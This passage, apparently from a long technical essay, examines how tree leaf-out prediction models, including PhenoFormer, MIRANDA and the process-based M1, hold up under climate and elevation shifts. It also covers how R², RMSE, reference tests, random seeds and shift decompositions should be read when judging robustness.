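| M1 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 11.6 days |

DANN's fall to −0.20 on the elevation split fits the bias argument, because the dates shift most there. But larch needles emerge 23 days later in that test set than in training, so full alignment would have made the larch predictions about 23 days too early. DANN's average RMSE over the five species was only 14.0 days, which suggests the alignment was incomplete. On the temperature split, DANN raised the RMSE from 9.6 to 9.8 days, far short of the 12 days in the example above. Choosing each network by its score on labelled validation dates may have favoured versions with weak alignment.

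The argument doesn't explain CORAL's fall to −0.16, because CORAL matches the variances and correlations of the features but not their means, so its mean prediction can change. The argument fits AdaBN better. AdaBN centres each feature with averages from the target data just before the linear decoder, and if those averages come only from the target, the mean prediction must be the same in both domains. ADDA starts from a trained network and then adjusts its feature extractor to confuse a discriminator. If this second stage leaves out the date loss, as in the original method, the features can lose information about dates, which may be why ADDA did worst on all three splits.

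### What MIRANDA changes

MIRANDA keeps DANN's gradient reversal but aligns features in the middle of the network, replaces source-or-target classification with an ordering by year, and changes how the second transformer layer normalises target data.

The plain network has a feature vector for each species and one for each day of weather. MIRANDA aligns the species vectors after the first transformer layer but not the final ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that this allows the domains to differ in the later part of the network. This is possible because the second layer also receives the vectors for the 365 days, which MIRANDA does not align and which can still carry information about how warm the spring was. If the second layer received only aligned features, everything it computed from them would also have the same distribution in both domains, and the bias would return.

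The second change concerns what the discriminator has to learn. In the chronological split, DANN treats 2002 and 2003 as different domains but 1951 and 2002 as the same one, although the climate changed gradually. MIRANDA's discriminator tries to give records from nearby years more similar features than records from distant years. For records i and j, its loss is

Loss = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

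Here s is the similarity between the features of two records, τ is 0.1, and k runs over all records that are at least as far in time from i as j is. Suppose there are three records, from 1990, 1992 and 2015. If the 1990 record has a similarity of 0.9 to the 1992 record and 0.4 to the 2015 record, the loss for the pair from 1990 and 1992 is 0.007. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. The discriminator is trained to reduce this loss, while the reversed gradient trains the first transformer layer to increase it by making the order of the years harder to recover from the features.

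This explanation does not work for the elevation split, where the source and target cover the same years. Hiding the year does not make high sites look like low ones. Yet ordering by year gave a higher R² on that split (0.22) than ordering by elevation (0.19). The year-based loss may help for a different reason, perhaps by discouraging the network from memorising individual springs.

The third change is hybrid layer normalisation. During training, the second transformer layer keeps running averages of the mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ of source features. When it processes a target record x, it uses those averages instead of the record's own mean and standard deviation:

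Normalised x = γ (x − μₛ) / σₛ + β

The learned constants γ and β are the same as in ordinary normalisation. If μₛ is 4 and σₛ is 1.63, the vector (2, 4, 6) still becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22), but (3, 6, 9) becomes (−0.61, 1.22, 3.06). This preserves the difference in size between the vectors, which could let the network predict later dates on the mountain. After adaptation, the predictions no longer seemed to stop near day 150. One drawback is that the user has to label each record as source or target, and the same weather can produce two different predicted dates depending on the label.

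#### The ablation

Jiang and colleagues also tested partial versions of their method. The table gives R².

| Version | Chronological | Temperature | Elevation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| DANN | 0.49 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| Alignment in the middle | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Alignment in the middle, ordering by year | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Alignment in the middle, hybrid normalisation | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
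| All three changes | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

They call alignment in the middle the most important improvement. That is true compared with DANN, where it recovers 0.32 on the elevation split, but it still leaves the network worse than one with no adaptation. It beats the plain network only when combined with at least one of the other two changes. They did not test hybrid normalisation on the plain network, so it is unclear how much it could achieve without alignment. If normalisation causes the plateau, that test would be the most useful missing experiment.

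The final gains are modest. On the elevation split, MIRANDA reduced the RMSE by 0.35 days and raised R² by 0.05, which is large compared with the variation between runs. It reduced the RMSE by 0.13 days on the temperature split and not at all on the chronological split. CORAL did about as well as MIRANDA on those two splits. Larch gained most on the elevation split, where its R² rose from 0.12 to 0.23, while the R² for horse chestnut rose only from about 0.25 to 0.26.

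Jiang and colleagues also present MIRANDA as more stable than M1, because the standard deviation of its R² on the elevation split was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for M1. This comparison may be unfair. The standard deviations for networks seem to cover only differences between runs, since the plain network's is 0.02 even though its R² varies by about 0.06 between species. M1's could include differences between its five separately fitted species models.

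### Why process-based models hold up

In the first study, R² differed by no more than 0.02 between the random and chronological splits for all eight process-based models of spring. Even the least accurate model fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, so a model can be robust to the shift and still have low accuracy.

The equations of these models determine how leaf-out dates respond to warmth. With a base of 5 °C and a threshold of 100 degree-days, warming from 10 to 12 °C shortens the wait for leaves from 20 days to about 14, but warming from 15 to 17 °C shortens it only from 10 days to about 8. The model predicts this diminishing effect without needing examples from warm springs, whereas a decision tree's predictions would level off outside its training range and a linear model's would continue in a straight line.

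Having few parameters probably helps too, but it does not fully explain the scores. Among the more complex models, one with nine parameters reached an R² of 0.51 on the chronological split, compared with 0.46 for one with eight and 0.41 for one with eleven. The eleven-parameter model describes the most physiology, including how buds become dormant in autumn. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues suggest that so many parameters may be hard to fit reliably. The networks relied on weather close to leaf-out, which also suggests that the winter cold period was rarely too short in these data, so models gained little by including it.

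Asse, Randin and colleagues (2020), in *Process-based models outcompete correlative models in projecting spring phenology of trees*, found the same trade-off with eight years of bud-opening dates for five species in the French Alps. Process-based models fitted the data less well than correlative models, which relate dates to climate statistically, but they were more robust, even when the researchers estimated every parameter from bud-opening dates. Using parameters measured in experiments made them slightly more robust. Asse and colleagues conclude that both the causal equations and the measurable parameters matter. The equations seem to matter more, since the measurements added little.

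Mo and Chen also found that process-based models forecast changes in spring vegetation across the Northern Hemisphere better than statistical models did. But the Swiss linear model is statistical too, and its performance dropped only slightly more than M1's, though it was lower overall. Much of the robustness may come from using a simple relation that continues in the right direction.

The evidence for process-based models is mixed. Olsson and Jönsson (2014), in *Process-based models not always better than empirical models for predicting budburst*, tested eleven models on birch and Norway spruce in four European countries. Most versions were more biased at higher spring temperatures and usually predicted bud opening too early. Olsson and Jönsson conclude that the models generally overestimated the effect of temperature. A tree ensemble makes the opposite mistake, because it stops responding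 to extra warmth.

Success on a mild shift also does not show which process-based model is right. M1 ignores winter cold, yet in the Swiss chronological split its RMSE differed by only 0.2 days from that of a nine-parameter model that includes it. The two models could differ much more after several degrees of warming. Asse and colleagues' models project that warmer winters will delay bud opening at low elevations, while warmer springs will advance it higher up. M1 cannot produce that delay. *Diverging models introduce large uncertainty in future climate warming impact* compares one model without a cold requirement to three with one, and reports that differences between models make leaf-out projections much less certain.

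M1's small advantage over the networks on recent years is also uncertain. In the first study, its RMSE on the chronological split averages 9.1 days over the five species with long records, the same as PhenoFormer's when it uses only weather data. In the second study, M1's RMSE is 8.6 days on the same species and years, and the plain network's is 9.0. Jiang and colleagues say they followed the earlier setup for M1, so it is unclear why its RMSE improved. On the elevation split, M1 has a higher R² than MIRANDA but also a higher RMSE, so their ranking depends on the measure.

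### Where every model fails: autumn

Process-based models have no such advantage for autumn leaf colouring, whose causes scientists understand less well. None of the ten autumn models in the first study had an R² above 0.04, even on random site-years. The table compares the best of them with the other models, using averages over seven species.

| Model | R², random site-years | R², random whole sites | R², chronological | RMSE, chronological |
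|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhenoFormer with coordinates and elevation | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 13.7 days |
| Gradient boosting, monthly weather | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.23 | 14.9 days |
| Best process-based model | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 13.9 days |
| Null model | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 14.6 days |

On the chronological split, boosting did worse than the null model. PhenoFormer's error was almost a day smaller than the null model's, but its R² was still negative, so predicting the mean date of the test decade would have been about as good.

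Boosting and PhenoFormer both scored 0.17 on random site-years but about zero at sites absent from training. They had learned little about the effect of weather, and most of their apparent skill must have come from learning when leaves usually change colour at each station. Boosting had no coordinates, so it probably identified stations by their climate. Warming would make this unreliable, because a mountain station's climate in a warm decade is more like that of a lower station, and boosting may then have predicted the wrong station's usual date.

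Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues also gave PhenoFormer the date the same tree leafed out in spring, but this barely changed the score. They suggest that the models may need other inputs, such as soil moisture. Autumn observations are also less certain than spring ones, because leaves change colour gradually and observers can disagree about the date, which adds error that no model of the weather can remove.

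## Reading the score

When Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues tested on the latest decade instead of on random site-years, the RMSE of PhenoFormer's best version rose from 8.5 to 9.0 days, while M1's fell from 9.4 to 8.9 days. M1 had no extra information about recent springs, so those springs may have been easier to predict. If so, the shift itself added more than half a day to PhenoFormer's error.

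### Easier and harder test sets

A change in a model's error between two test sets has two parts:

Change in error = change in difficulty + loss from the shift

If the shift did not make M1's predictions worse, the −0.5 day change in its error reflects only the change in difficulty, and the shift added 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 day to PhenoFormer's error. Using ratios or squared errors gives almost the same answer.

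Warming accounts for only part of that one-day increase in error. When the models were tested on whole years chosen at random, so that the springs were new but no warmer, PhenoFormer's error was 8.9 days and M1's was 9.3. By the same subtraction, PhenoFormer's error rose by 0.5 days because the test years were new and by another 0.5 days because they were also the most recent.

All eight process-based models had smaller errors on the latest decade, by 0.2 to 0.5 days. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues suggest this is because leaves open at more consistent times in warm springs. In the rolling test with 30-year windows, these models' errors were also 0.7 days smaller on the later period, but this doesn't show that warmth was the reason. More careful observers or a more accurate weather grid would also make later dates easier to predict.

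Other evidence for the warm-spring explanation is mixed. *Global warming reduces leaf-out and flowering synchrony among individuals* (Zohner, Mo and Renner, 2018) found the opposite effect within plant populations, with warmer temperatures reducing synchrony by up to 55%. *Plant phenological synchrony increases under rapid within-spring warming* (Wang, Tang and Chen, 2016) found that nearby plants leafed out closer together when temperatures rose quickly in spring, and concludes that synchrony depends on the speed of warming, not its magnitude. Both papers compare plants with one another, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that predicts one date per species at each site.

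M1's errors for single species, in days, also fit poorly with a decade that was easier for every tree:

| Species | Random site-years | Latest decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse chestnut | 10.0 | 7.8 | −2.2 |
| Hazel | 11.6 | 10.3 | −1.3 |
| Rowan | 9.3 | 8.8 | −0.5 |
| Beech | 7.9 | 7.7 | −0.2 |
| Small-leaved lime | 8.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 |
| Large-leaved lime | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| Larch | 9.8 | 9.7 | −0.1 |
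| Birch | 8.9 | 9.1 | +0.2 |
| Spruce | 9.8 | 10.2 | +0.4 |

Horse chestnut and hazel account for almost nine-tenths of the average improvement. PhenoFormer's best version also improved on both, by 1.0 days for horse chestnut and 0.3 days for hazel, so their recent dates were probably easier to predict. It is not obvious why warm springs would help with these two species and not with spruce.

M1 can serve as a control for difficulty if whatever makes the test easier or harder affects both models about equally, and if M1's equations still describe the trees in the test conditions. If the shift also makes M1 less accurate, subtracting M1's change from the network's hides part of the network's loss. M1 is therefore a poor control on the elevation split, where mountain trees may need less warmth than the valley trees it was fitted to. It would also be a poor control for very mild winters, because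 it has no term for winter cold.

The subtraction can also exaggerate the network's loss if M1's equations suit warm springs better than cold ones. Using more than one simple model as a control reduces this risk. The linear model's error fell by only 0.2 days on the latest decade, so PhenoFormer's loss is 0.7 days instead of 1.0 when that model is the control.

### Training on the test conditions

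A better control is a model of the same kind trained on data from the test conditions. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, illustrates why with the task of detecting wheat heads in photographs. Suppose the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to tell apart, whatever images the model trained on. A comparison with held-out European images would count this extra difficulty as an effect of the shift.

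The benchmark describes several reference tests, including these:

| Reference test | Training data | Test data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Original conditions | Original conditions | Does not control for difficulty |
| Test-to-test | New conditions | New conditions | Needs as many labelled records from the new conditions as from the original ones |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | New conditions | The model must fit both conditions, which can make the reference score too low |

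Largeau and colleagues' robustness gap uses the test-to-test comparison. None of the ten datasets in *WILDS* had enough labelled test data for this, so the paper uses mixed-to-test where it can, replacing some of the original training records with records from the new conditions. In one dataset, a model learns to classify land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. In the worst region, accuracy was 32.3% after ordinary training and 48.6% after mixed training. For wheat heads, the figures were 49.6% and 63.3%. Both versions of each model were tested on the new conditions, so the difficulty of those conditions can't explain the gaps.

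The gaps may be slightly too small, because the benchmark's developers chose the model settings on a shifted validation set and reused them for the reference. The developers also left out datasets without a large drop in performance, so the selection favours large gaps, as in Wild-Time.

The train-to-train comparison is good enough when the training and test conditions are interchangeable. In one dataset of wildlife photographs, hundreds of cameras are divided at random between the training and test sets, so there is no reason to expect photographs from the test cameras to be harder for a model. The same applies to the Swiss split by random whole sites, but not to a split that holds out the latest decade.

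Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues may already have most of a matched reference for 2013 to 2022. Each of their ten runs on random whole years held out about 15% of the years for testing, so a year such as 2015 should have been a test year in one or two runs, and the network had usually trained on other years from the same decade. Scoring only the test years from that decade would show how well a network predicts them when it has trained on the recent climate. About two of the ten years were probably never tested, so a few more runs would be needed.

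### An unsuitable reference test

In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into a problem with the reference test for networks that imitate climate models. These networks predict the temperature and precipitation that a full climate model would simulate from greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions. The researchers expected a "time shift" to make predictions harder, but the error was lower than in the reference test in 37 of 40 comparisons, by up to 25%. The comparisons covered four networks, five climate models and two variables.

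| | Reference test | "Time shift" test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1850–2014 and three future scenarios up to 2100 | 1850–2014 |
| Test data | A fourth future scenario, presumably 2015–2100 | 2015–2023 |

The "time shift" test covers the nine years right after the training period, while the reference runs to the end of the century, when the climate has changed much more and the networks can make larger errors. The training data also differ, so we can't isolate the effect of time from this comparison. Navarro, Li and colleagues suggest that one network, ClimaX, may capture changes over time especially well, but a simpler explanation is that the test is easier. They could check this by scoring the reference networks on 2015–2023 alone.

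They also held out each of the other three scenarios in turn. U-Net, a plain convolutional network, had temperature errors 45% to 67% above the reference on the lowest-emissions scenario and 28% to 69% above it on the highest-emissions one. On the third scenario, its errors were 11% to 25% below the reference. That scenario's emissions fall between those of other scenarios, so if the network trained on those scenarios, it mostly had to interpolate.

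Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used a better reference in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*. They took training data only from 1850–2014, held out a random tenth of that period as the reference test set, and also tested the same networks on 2015–2023. The table gives the change in error for each of two climate models. ConvLSTM is a convolutional network that also carries information forward through time.

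| Network | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −2.9% and −1.3% | +2.3% and +1.6% |
| ConvLSTM | −3.6% and −2.0% | +1.9% and +0.4% |
| ClimaX | +4.8% and +2.6% | +5.2% and +2.8% |

The large improvements disappeared. The comparison is train-to-train, so the test years can still differ in difficulty. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues suggest that temperature may be easier to predict in 2015–2023 because of the strong, steady warming.

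ClimaX had both the lowest errors and the largest increases, which the paper interprets as a tension between accuracy and stability. Part of this pattern may come from measuring the increases as percentages, since an increase of 0.04 is 5% of an error of 0.8 but only 4% of an error of 1.0. ClimaX had also been pretrained on historical climate simulations, which probably included the reference years but hardly any of the later test period. That would make its reference error too low and the increase look larger.

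All the networks had high errors, between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. If these errors are in standard deviations of the target, always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. A network that has learned so little has little accuracy to lose, so a small change in its error under a shift is weak evidence that it is robust.

### R² on test sets with different spreads

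R² can fall even if the errors stay the same, because it also depends on the spread of the test targets. Suppose a model predicts dates with an RMSE of 9 days on two test sets. R² is 0.50 on the set whose dates have a standard deviation of 12.7 days, and 0.19 on the set where the standard deviation is 10 days. Someone who saw only the R² values would think the model had failed on the second set.

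The published scores are enough to check for this, because rearranging the definition gives

Spread of test dates = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

For the plain network of Jiang and colleagues, the results are:

| Split | R² | RMSE | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 0.50 | 8.96 days | 12.7 days |
| Temperature | 0.41 | 9.56 days | 12.4 days |
| Elevation | 0.17 | 11.67 days | 12.8 days |

The observed values have nearly the same spread in all three test sets, so the fall in R² from 0.50 on the chronological split to 0.17 on the elevation split reflects larger errors. The mean squared error is about 70% higher on the elevation split.

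The calculation is approximate because Jiang and colleagues averaged each score over five species. All models in a split are tested against the same dates, so their scores should imply the same spread, and any differences indicate how rough the estimate is. On the elevation split, MIRANDA's scores also give 12.8 days, but M1's give 13.3.

R² can also stay the same when a model's errors change. In the first Swiss study, M1's R² was 0.52 on both random site-years and the latest decade, although its RMSE was half a day lower on the latest decade. The dates also varied less in that decade, which offset the effect of the smaller errors on R².

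The network could have been much better than the null model despite its R² of 0.17, because R² compares it with the mean of the test dates, while the null model predicts the mean of the training dates. If leaves at the high sites opened 20 days later on average than at the training sites (the figure for larch needles is 23 days), and the test dates had a spread of 12.8 days, the null model's RMSE would be √(12.8² + 20²) = 23.7 days, about twice the network's. Reporting RMSE, the spread of the test dates and the null model's score together would make this clear.

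### When measures disagree

On the elevation split, M1 did better than MIRANDA on R² and mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign, but worse on root mean square error (RMSE).

| Measure | M1 | MIRANDA | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.25 | 0.22 | M1 |
| MAE | 8.53 days | 8.63 days | M1 |
| RMSE | 11.56 days | 11.32 days | MIRANDA |

RMSE and MAE can rank two models differently because RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight. A model with errors of 2, 2, 2 and 14 days has an MAE of 5 days and an RMSE of 7.2 days. A model with four errors of 6 days has an MAE and RMSE of 6 days, so it is worse by MAE but better by RMSE.

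Dividing RMSE by MAE roughly indicates how common large errors are. For normally distributed errors, the ratio is about 1.25. M1's ratio rises from 1.28 on the chronological split to 1.36 on the elevation split, while MIRANDA's barely changes, from 1.32 to 1.31. At the high sites, M1 probably makes smaller typical errors than MIRANDA but more very large ones.

The disagreement between R² and RMSE has a different cause. For one species on one test set, they always rank two models the same way, because the spread of the dates is the same for both models. They can disagree only after averaging, as in this invented example with two species:

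| | Spread of dates | RMSE, model A | RMSE, model B | R², model A | R², model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 10 days | 7 days | 9 days | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Species 2 | 20 days | 18 days | 15 days | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average | | 12.5 days | 12.0 days | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Model A has the better average R² because it does well on the species with little spread, where an error of a given size reduces R² more, while Model B has the better average RMSE because its error is three days smaller on the other species. Publishing the scores for each species shows why the two averages rank the models differently.

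The developer should choose the main measure before the test, based on how much different errors harm the user. If one error of 20 days does more harm than two errors of 10 days, RMSE is the better choice. The differences between M1 and MIRANDA are so small that I would call the result a tie.

### Changed proportions

A classifier's accuracy can fall because the test set contains a larger share of a difficult class. Suppose a model identifies trees in photographs and is right about 90% of beeches and 60% of larches. If 80% of the test trees are beeches and 20% are larches, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. At higher sites, where half the trees are larches, it is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. Accuracy falls by nine points although the model recognises each species as well as before.

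Reweighting separates this effect from a real loss in recognition. Suppose the model gets only 88% of the beeches and 56% of the larches right at the higher sites, which makes its accuracy there 72%. With the original proportions, those rates would give 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 56 = 81.6%. Of the fall from 84% to 72%, 2.4 points come from worse recognition and 9.6 from the new proportions. This breakdown depends slightly on which proportions the developer uses. With equal numbers of both species, worse recognition accounts for 3 points, because the larches, on which the model lost more accuracy, carry more weight.

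*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies this remedy to models that answer questions about a passage of text. Its new test sets had slightly different mixtures of answer types, so the researchers reweighted the scores by how often each type occurred. They also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand to compare the reasoning involved. Questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts more often needed world knowledge, while those about *New York Times* articles more often required combining several sentences. Reweighting by answer type would not correct for such differences.

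Reweighting is also impossible when nobody knows which records belong to the difficult group. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) considers a test set of easy and hard images, and a new test set with different proportions of the two. Suppose every model gets 99% of the easy images right, and the share of hard images rises from 10% to 20%. A model that gets half of the hard images right falls from 94.1% to 89.2%, and one that gets 70% of them right falls from 96.1% to 93.2%. The better model's lead doubles from 2 to 4 percentage points. The real models showed a similar pattern, with accuracies on the old and new test sets lying close to a straight line.

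Regression scores have the same problem. Both Swiss studies average over species, so a change in the number of records per species doesn't affect the average directly. But the number of sites grew over the decades. If mountain sites are harder to predict and make up more of the recent records, the average error will rise even if the climate stays the same. Separate scores for each elevation band would show whether this has happened.

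### Random seeds

Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds get different scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points.

Almost all of that difference was luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and selected the quarter of the runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. Choosing the best seed on a random test set is therefore pointless, at least for networks trained for as long as these.

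When the test data came from a different distribution, however, the runs also differed in their real accuracy. A single run on a shifted test set can therefore be unrepresentative, even if the test set is very large. In *WILDS*, for example, networks trained to detect tumours in tissue images averaged 70.3% accuracy on images from an unseen hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between repeated runs.

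The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. For ten independent runs, the standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by √10. On the elevation split, the standard deviation of R² is 0.02 for the plain network and 0.04 for MIRANDA. If these figures describe differences between runs, the standard errors are 0.006 and 0.013. MIRANDA's lead of 0.05 is then more than three times the standard error of the difference (√(0.006² + 0.013²) = 0.014), so random seeds are unlikely to explain it. A different set of high sites could still give a different gap.

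### Few independent years

Repeating a run with a new seed doesn't add any new springs to the test, and the Swiss chronological test set has only ten.

Suppose a model's average error over all sites varies from spring to spring with a standard deviation of 3 days, and single sites vary around that average by another 8 days. With 100 sites in each of ten springs, the standard error of the model's average bias is

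√(3²/10 + 8²/1,000) = 0.98 days

Treating all 1,000 records as independent would give a standard error of √((3² + 8²)/1,000) = 0.27 days. A bias of 0.8 days would then look well established when it could easily be due to chance. Adding more sites would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from having only ten springs.

A paired comparison by year makes better use of the data because both models are tested on the same springs. The developer computes both models' RMSE for each year and takes the difference. Resampling the ten differences with replacement many times then gives a range for the average difference, though the range is rough because it comes from only ten years.

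Counting the years in which one model wins is even simpler. If two models are equally good and the years are independent, one of them will win at least eight of the ten years about 11% of the time, and at least nine about 2% of the time. Winning eight years out of ten is therefore fairly weak evidence that one model is better. On the elevation split, the developer should resample whole sites as well as whole years, because the test set contains a limited number of both.

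### Repeated use of one test set

A test set also becomes less reliable when researchers use it repeatedly to choose between models. If 20 models are equally good but their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 days, the model with the lowest measured error will look about 0.19 days better than it is. Several of the adaptation methods differ by less than that on the Swiss chronological split.

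Jiang and colleagues included M1 because it had been the strongest process-based model in the first study, which used the same test decade. Choosing the best of eight models and then testing it again on the same decade favours M1, but the effect is probably small because M1 was also the best process-based model on the other three splits.

A fresh test set can reveal such effects only if it is no harder than the old one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers had long used to compare models. The new images were meant to resemble the originals closely, yet accuracy dropped sharply. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point.

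The researchers note that their collection method could have picked harder images more often, which could explain the lower scores better than years of tuning on the old images. The straight-line pattern on CIFAR-10 also suggests a difference in difficulty, because heavy tuning would probably have hurt some models much more than others and changed their ranking.

The record in both studies of the Swiss trees ends in 2022, so the cleanest new test would be the springs since then. If observers kept recording, there are now four, from 2023 to 2026. A developer could finalise the models and the measure first, then score the models once on those years. One model could still win all four springs by chance, since one of two equally good models would do so one time in eight.

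## What the drop says about deployment

When a developer finds a real rise in error on a shifted test set, whether users will see the same rise depends on its cause. If the latest decade had more of the springs that the model always predicts badly, the error will rise and fall with how often such springs occur. If the trees now respond differently to the same weather, the error will probably last until someone retrains the model on recent dates.

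### Dividing the drop into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in a model's average loss by cause. The loss can be the absolute or squared error. RMSE does not split this way because it is the square root of an average.

Write R(x) for the model's average loss on records with input x under training conditions, and R′(x) for its average loss on records with the same input under test conditions. The method also needs a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both sets:

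s(x) ∝ p(x) p′(x) / (p(x) + p′(x))

Here p and p′ are the densities of the training and test inputs. With E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the change in loss is

E_P′[R′] − E_P[R] = (E_S[R] − E_P[R]) + E_S[R′ − R] + (E_P′[R′] − E_S[R′])

The first term is large if the inputs common to both sets are harder than the average training input. The middle term measures the effect of changing only the relation between the inputs and the target, with the inputs held fixed. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

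In this invented example, the errors are mean absolute errors in days:

| Spring | Share of training years | Share of test years | Error, training conditions | Error, test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 40% | 0% | 6 | – |
| Ordinary | 40% | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Mild | 20% | 40% | 8 | 9 |
| Warm | 0% | 40% | – | 12 |

Only ordinary and mild springs occur in both sets. The formula for s gives 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 for ordinary springs and 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 for mild ones. The two values are equal, so each type of spring makes up half of the shared distribution.

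| Mix of springs | Errors used | Average | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training conditions | 6.8 | | |
| Shared | Training conditions | 7.5 | +0.7 | Hard inputs are more frequent |
| Shared | Test conditions | 8.5 | +1.0 | The relation has changed |
| Test | Test conditions | 10.0 | +1.5 | Inputs are rare or absent in training |

The one day attributed to a changed relation comes entirely from ordinary and mild springs. Warm springs have an error of 12 days under test conditions, but R(x) is undefined for them because the training years had no warm springs. The network may extrapolate badly, or the trees may respond to great warmth in a way that cooler springs could not reveal. The data cannot separate these explanations, so the formula puts the whole effect in the last part, which is the part a developer most needs to understand in a warming climate.

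The middle term can mislead even where the sets overlap, because it measures the change in one model's error rather than how much the relation changed. If a model predicted leaf-out too late in mild springs and the trees then began to leaf out later, the model's error would fall and the term would be negative. If observers became less careful, the term would be positive even if the trees had not changed.

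#### Estimating the parts

The estimate uses a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs, like the one used to measure a shift. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier assigns an input a probability c of coming from the test set, each training record gets weight c and each test record gets weight 1 − c. The reweighted records approximate the shared distribution.

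Cai and colleagues measure the training-condition loss on held-out records, so that overfitting is not mistaken for a shift. In the Swiss record, the held-out records should be whole years. Otherwise the network would have trained on data from the same spring at other sites, which would lower R(x). It would not have that advantage in the test decade, and the resulting rise in loss would look like a changed relation.

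A classifier given 2,555 daily values could also recognise individual years, which would leave almost no overlap between the training and test data. The method allows a few summaries in place of x, such as winter and spring temperature, but the middle term then includes changes in any weather the summaries omit.

#### Three cases with known causes

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They constructed the shifts, so they knew what the decomposition should find.

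| Training data | Target | Cause found | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Inputs absent in training | Collect records from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under | All ages | Changed mix of inputs | Reweight the existing records | 69% to 80% |

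In the first case, education can have the same effect on employment in both states. People in Maryland tend to have more education, but education was not one of the model's inputs. That omission alone can change the relation between the inputs and employment, as omitting soil water could for leaf-out.

On satellite images, the decomposition showed that DANN, the adversarial adaptation method, reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels. On the later images, DANN did no better than ordinary training. This supports the earlier argument that alignment can match records whose targets differ.

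### Which cause dominates in practice

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same decomposition to tabular data from the US census and traffic records. Their testbed, WhyShift, compares 22 methods with 200 settings each. The table shows the seven shifts they selected to illustrate different patterns. Its last column gives the R² of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all the models.

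| Prediction | Shift | Drop in points | Share from changed relation | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Length of taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severity of road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
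| Public health insurance | New York state, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

A changed relation caused most of the drop in all five shifts between places. According to the paper's introduction, it was the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs with a drop above eight points, while a later section reports that it caused over half the drop in 87.2% of them. It is not quite clear which pairs these figures cover, because the six natural settings have 169 possible pairs in total, including the New York pair, whose drop was only 6.4 points.

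The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, first version 2023) tests 45 methods on 172 pairs of distributions from eight datasets. It again finds that the most common kind of shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and that methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are the reason. Adding English proficiency to the income model raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7%. It did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so a remedy for one target may not help with another. They also found that 250 labelled records from the group where the relation between inputs and income changed most helped more than 250 random records from Puerto Rico.

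The Swiss elevation split resembles the shifts between places, since mountain trees may differ genetically from valley trees. The chronological split resembles the New York case, where the inputs changed more than the relation between inputs and outcome. That is mildly encouraging for predictions of the near future, but the New York evidence covers only one census question in one state over seven years.

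### Does ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

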